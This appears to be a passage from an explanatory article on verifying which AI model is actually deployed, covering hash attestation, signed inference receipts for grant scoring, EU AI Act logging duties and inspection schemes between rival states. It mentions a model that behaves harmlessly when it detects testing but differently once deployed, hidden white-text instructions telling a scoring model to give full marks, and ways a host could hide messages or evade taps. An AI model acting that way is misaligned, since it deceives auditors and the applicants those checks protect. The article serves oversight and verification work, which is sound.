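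The opposite error is less dangerous but could be common. If the provider fine-tunes A slightly to correct an outdated fact, the hash changes completely. A customer's software then rejects a model nearly identical to the audited one, even though the mismatch shows only that nobody has tested these exact weights.

Tools matter because a model that is harmless as a chatbot may be able to break into computers once it has a command line. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of control over AI, says it is very hard to ensure that test results mean much outside the settings of the test.

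Even an unchanged system can behave differently in use if the model recognises that it is being tested. Apollo Research (2026) warns that a model capable of deception may try to appear harmless in an evaluation and act differently once deployed. Every hash would still match. Keeping the test prompts secret wouldn't necessarily help, because a question the model has never seen can still look like a test.

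### Recording more than the weights

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (April 2026) proposes a design that covers more of the system than a model hash does. It is for public agencies that use a language model to help score funding proposals. The agency wants to hide its scoring rubric so that applicants can't tailor their proposals to the model, but a rejected applicant may want evidence that the agency applied the declared model and rubric to the proposal as submitted.

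The agency first signs a list of hashes for the approved model, rubric, prompt template and software, and publishes it in a log. For each proposal, the TEE then signs

*E* = {H_orig, H_can, H_I, H_O, *M*, *A*, *τ*, *O*}

The terms are:

- H_orig is the hash of the file the applicant submitted, and H_can is the hash of a cleaned-up version of its text.
- H_I is the hash of everything the model received, including the rubric and the instructions.
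- *O* is the model's evaluation, and H_O is its hash.
- *M* is the measurement of the model, rubric, prompt template and software.
- *A* is the hardware's attestation report.
- *τ* is a timestamp from an outside authority.

Here a new prompt template changes *M*, so it no longer matches the published list. A safety audit could work the same way if the audit record and the receipts both covered the system prompt, filters and tools as well as the weights. Harmless edits would then more often cause a mismatch between the receipts and the audit record, so auditors would have to say in advance which changes require a new test.

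The cleaning step removes hidden instructions, such as an instruction to give full marks written in white text on a white background. The cleaning happens outside the TEE, so the attestation doesn't cover it. An official could delete a paragraph from a proposal and log the hash of the shortened text. To catch this, an auditor has to repeat the cleaning on the original file and compare the result with H_can. The agency could also rerun the evaluation and keep the score it prefers, as a provider could with PAL\*M.

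The design has no prototype or measurements. The signed record doesn't show that the model is unbiased or that the rubric is sensible, and a human panel still makes the funding decision. The paper recommends that somebody other than the agency keep the list of approved hashes, because the agency has a conflict of interest.

### What the law asks for

The EU's AI Act requires records of several kinds. Article 12 says that high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, must be able to log events automatically, and Article 19 makes providers keep the logs for at least six months. Article 11 and Annex IV require technical documentation, including the system's version and test reports that the responsible people have dated and signed. (These high-risk duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them.)

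Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document their testing and its results. Article 55 requires providers to evaluate models that pose a systemic risk, including with adversarial tests.

None of these articles requires a model hash, a TEE or an inference receipt. A provider can meet them with ordinary logs and documents it writes itself, which are no harder to falsify than the model name in an API response. The Act also lets the Commission evaluate general-purpose models itself, through an API or by other technical means. If it used the public API, it would find it as hard as any other auditor to know which weights produced the responses.

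Researchers often present attestation as a way to comply with such rules, but that is their interpretation, not an official requirement. *Attestable Audits* lists the AI Act, a Colorado law and a 2023 White House executive order among the measures that have mandated audits, although President Trump had revoked the order five months before the paper appeared. It also suggests that future laws might endorse its technique. The grant evaluation paper refers to the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency. The paper argues that attestation helps people contest a decision but doesn't by itself satisfy rules against discrimination.

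In September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA signed a voluntary document presented by President Trump. NPR reports that it includes a pledge to work with an independent auditor or evaluator to assess the companies' safety practices. A company could keep that pledge by letting an auditor review its procedures, without giving anyone evidence about the weights it serves.

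### Attestation between rival states

Governments may one day want this kind of evidence from each other. *AViD Workshop 2026* notes that OpenAI has written about coordinating a slowdown at critical moments, and that leaders at Anthropic and Google DeepMind have said a collective slowdown would be preferable. Each side of such an agreement would want to know that the other was keeping to it.

Suppose two states agree that their large data centres will run only models that have passed a joint safety test, and they publish the hashes of those models. With hardware attestation, each server could sign receipts containing an approved hash. Much of the hardware is already on sale, the weights and prompts stay secret, and inspectors don't have to install equipment in the other state's buildings.

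This works only if the chip maker is honest and the host state can't extract a key, and neither is a safe assumption here. Trask and colleagues require that the cloud company and the chip maker don't collude. That is reasonable for a commercial audit, but a government might be able to compel both companies. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are all American, so China would have to trust companies that are subject to US law. The United States would have to trust receipts from machines in buildings that China controls. The grant evaluation paper, which covers a much less contentious use, also warns that a state may be able to forge attestations that an ordinary attacker couldn't.

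Receipts also can't rule out that another machine was running a banned model, because they can show only that an approved model gave certain answers.

### Checking without chips that both sides trust

Some researchers therefore propose a system in which each state trusts only its own devices. It watches the cables between a group of AI servers and the outside world, and works roughly like this:

1. A passive splitter on each fibre-optic cable copies the light to a simple device that the inspecting state supplies, called a network tap.
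2. The tap hashes all the traffic and sends only the signed hashes to the inspectors. These are commitments, so the host can't change its story later.
3. The host stores the traffic, or keeps enough information to reproduce it exactly.
4. The inspectors later pick some hashes at random. The host brings the matching traffic and the model's weights to a guarded checking room on its own site.
5. Computers from both states separately rerun the model on the recorded inputs and compare the results with the recorded outputs.
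6. The room releases only an agreed answer, such as "this came from an approved model".

The host doesn't have to trust the inspectors' tap, because another splitter lets it confirm that only the correct hashes leave the building. Both sides have to inspect the splitters, one-way links and enclosures, but these are much simpler than processors. The inspectors can do the recomputation on a GPU they don't trust. A small, simple device of their own gives the GPU the inputs but not the answer the host claims, so a rigged GPU can't just repeat that answer.

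This approach assumes an adversary with the best hacking skills in the world who wants to avoid being caught. Inspectors need to catch such an adversary only once. As in Guo and colleagues' audits, about 3,000 random checks give a 95% chance of catching violations that affect 0.1% of the recorded workloads, regardless of the size of the data centre. But random checks give no protection against a state willing to break the agreement openly.

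There are also practical problems. A rerun must reproduce the model's output exactly, so the host must record details such as batch sizes. Otherwise, machines running the same model could give different outputs, and the host could hide messages in the small differences. Guards or cameras have to watch the equipment continuously. The host might also send data past the taps by radio or through the power lines. When a check fails, the host can blame a fault, so the two states need an agreed way to investigate before they accuse each other. Training is harder to check because the servers exchange far more data with each other during training than when answering questions.

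More than 100 researchers and engineers discussed these and other methods at the AViD workshop on 17 May 2026. *AViD Workshop 2026* concludes that proving which version of a model is running is feasible with current methods and commercially useful. A main reason it gives for doing so is to show that the deployed model is the one that was audited. It is more cautious about attestation from a rival state's data centre. It also says that confidential computing isn't yet practical at scale for the most powerful models, whose weights take up several terabytes.

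The workshop report recommends combining hardware, cryptography and outside measurement, since each can fail in a different way. Roy Rinberg of Harvard presented a prototype that deals with models giving different answers to the same input. Mauricio Baker of RAND proposed making machines prove what is in their memory, or that they have erased it, which would avoid replacing the data centre's hardware. Power sensors give only a rough picture, which could make them easier for a state with commercial secrets to accept.

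The report also predicted that real-time proofs for frontier models would become plausible in the coming years. FlashProve, released about five months later, brings them closer, though it handles only short texts. Such proofs could eventually replace the checking room, because the host could show that an approved model produced the recorded output without bringing the model's weights or customers' data to a machine the inspectors control. The inspectors would still need the taps to know which outputs to ask about.

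None of these methods would find a data centre that a state had kept secret. To rule out such a site, inspectors would need to track where large numbers of AI chips go after they leave the factory.
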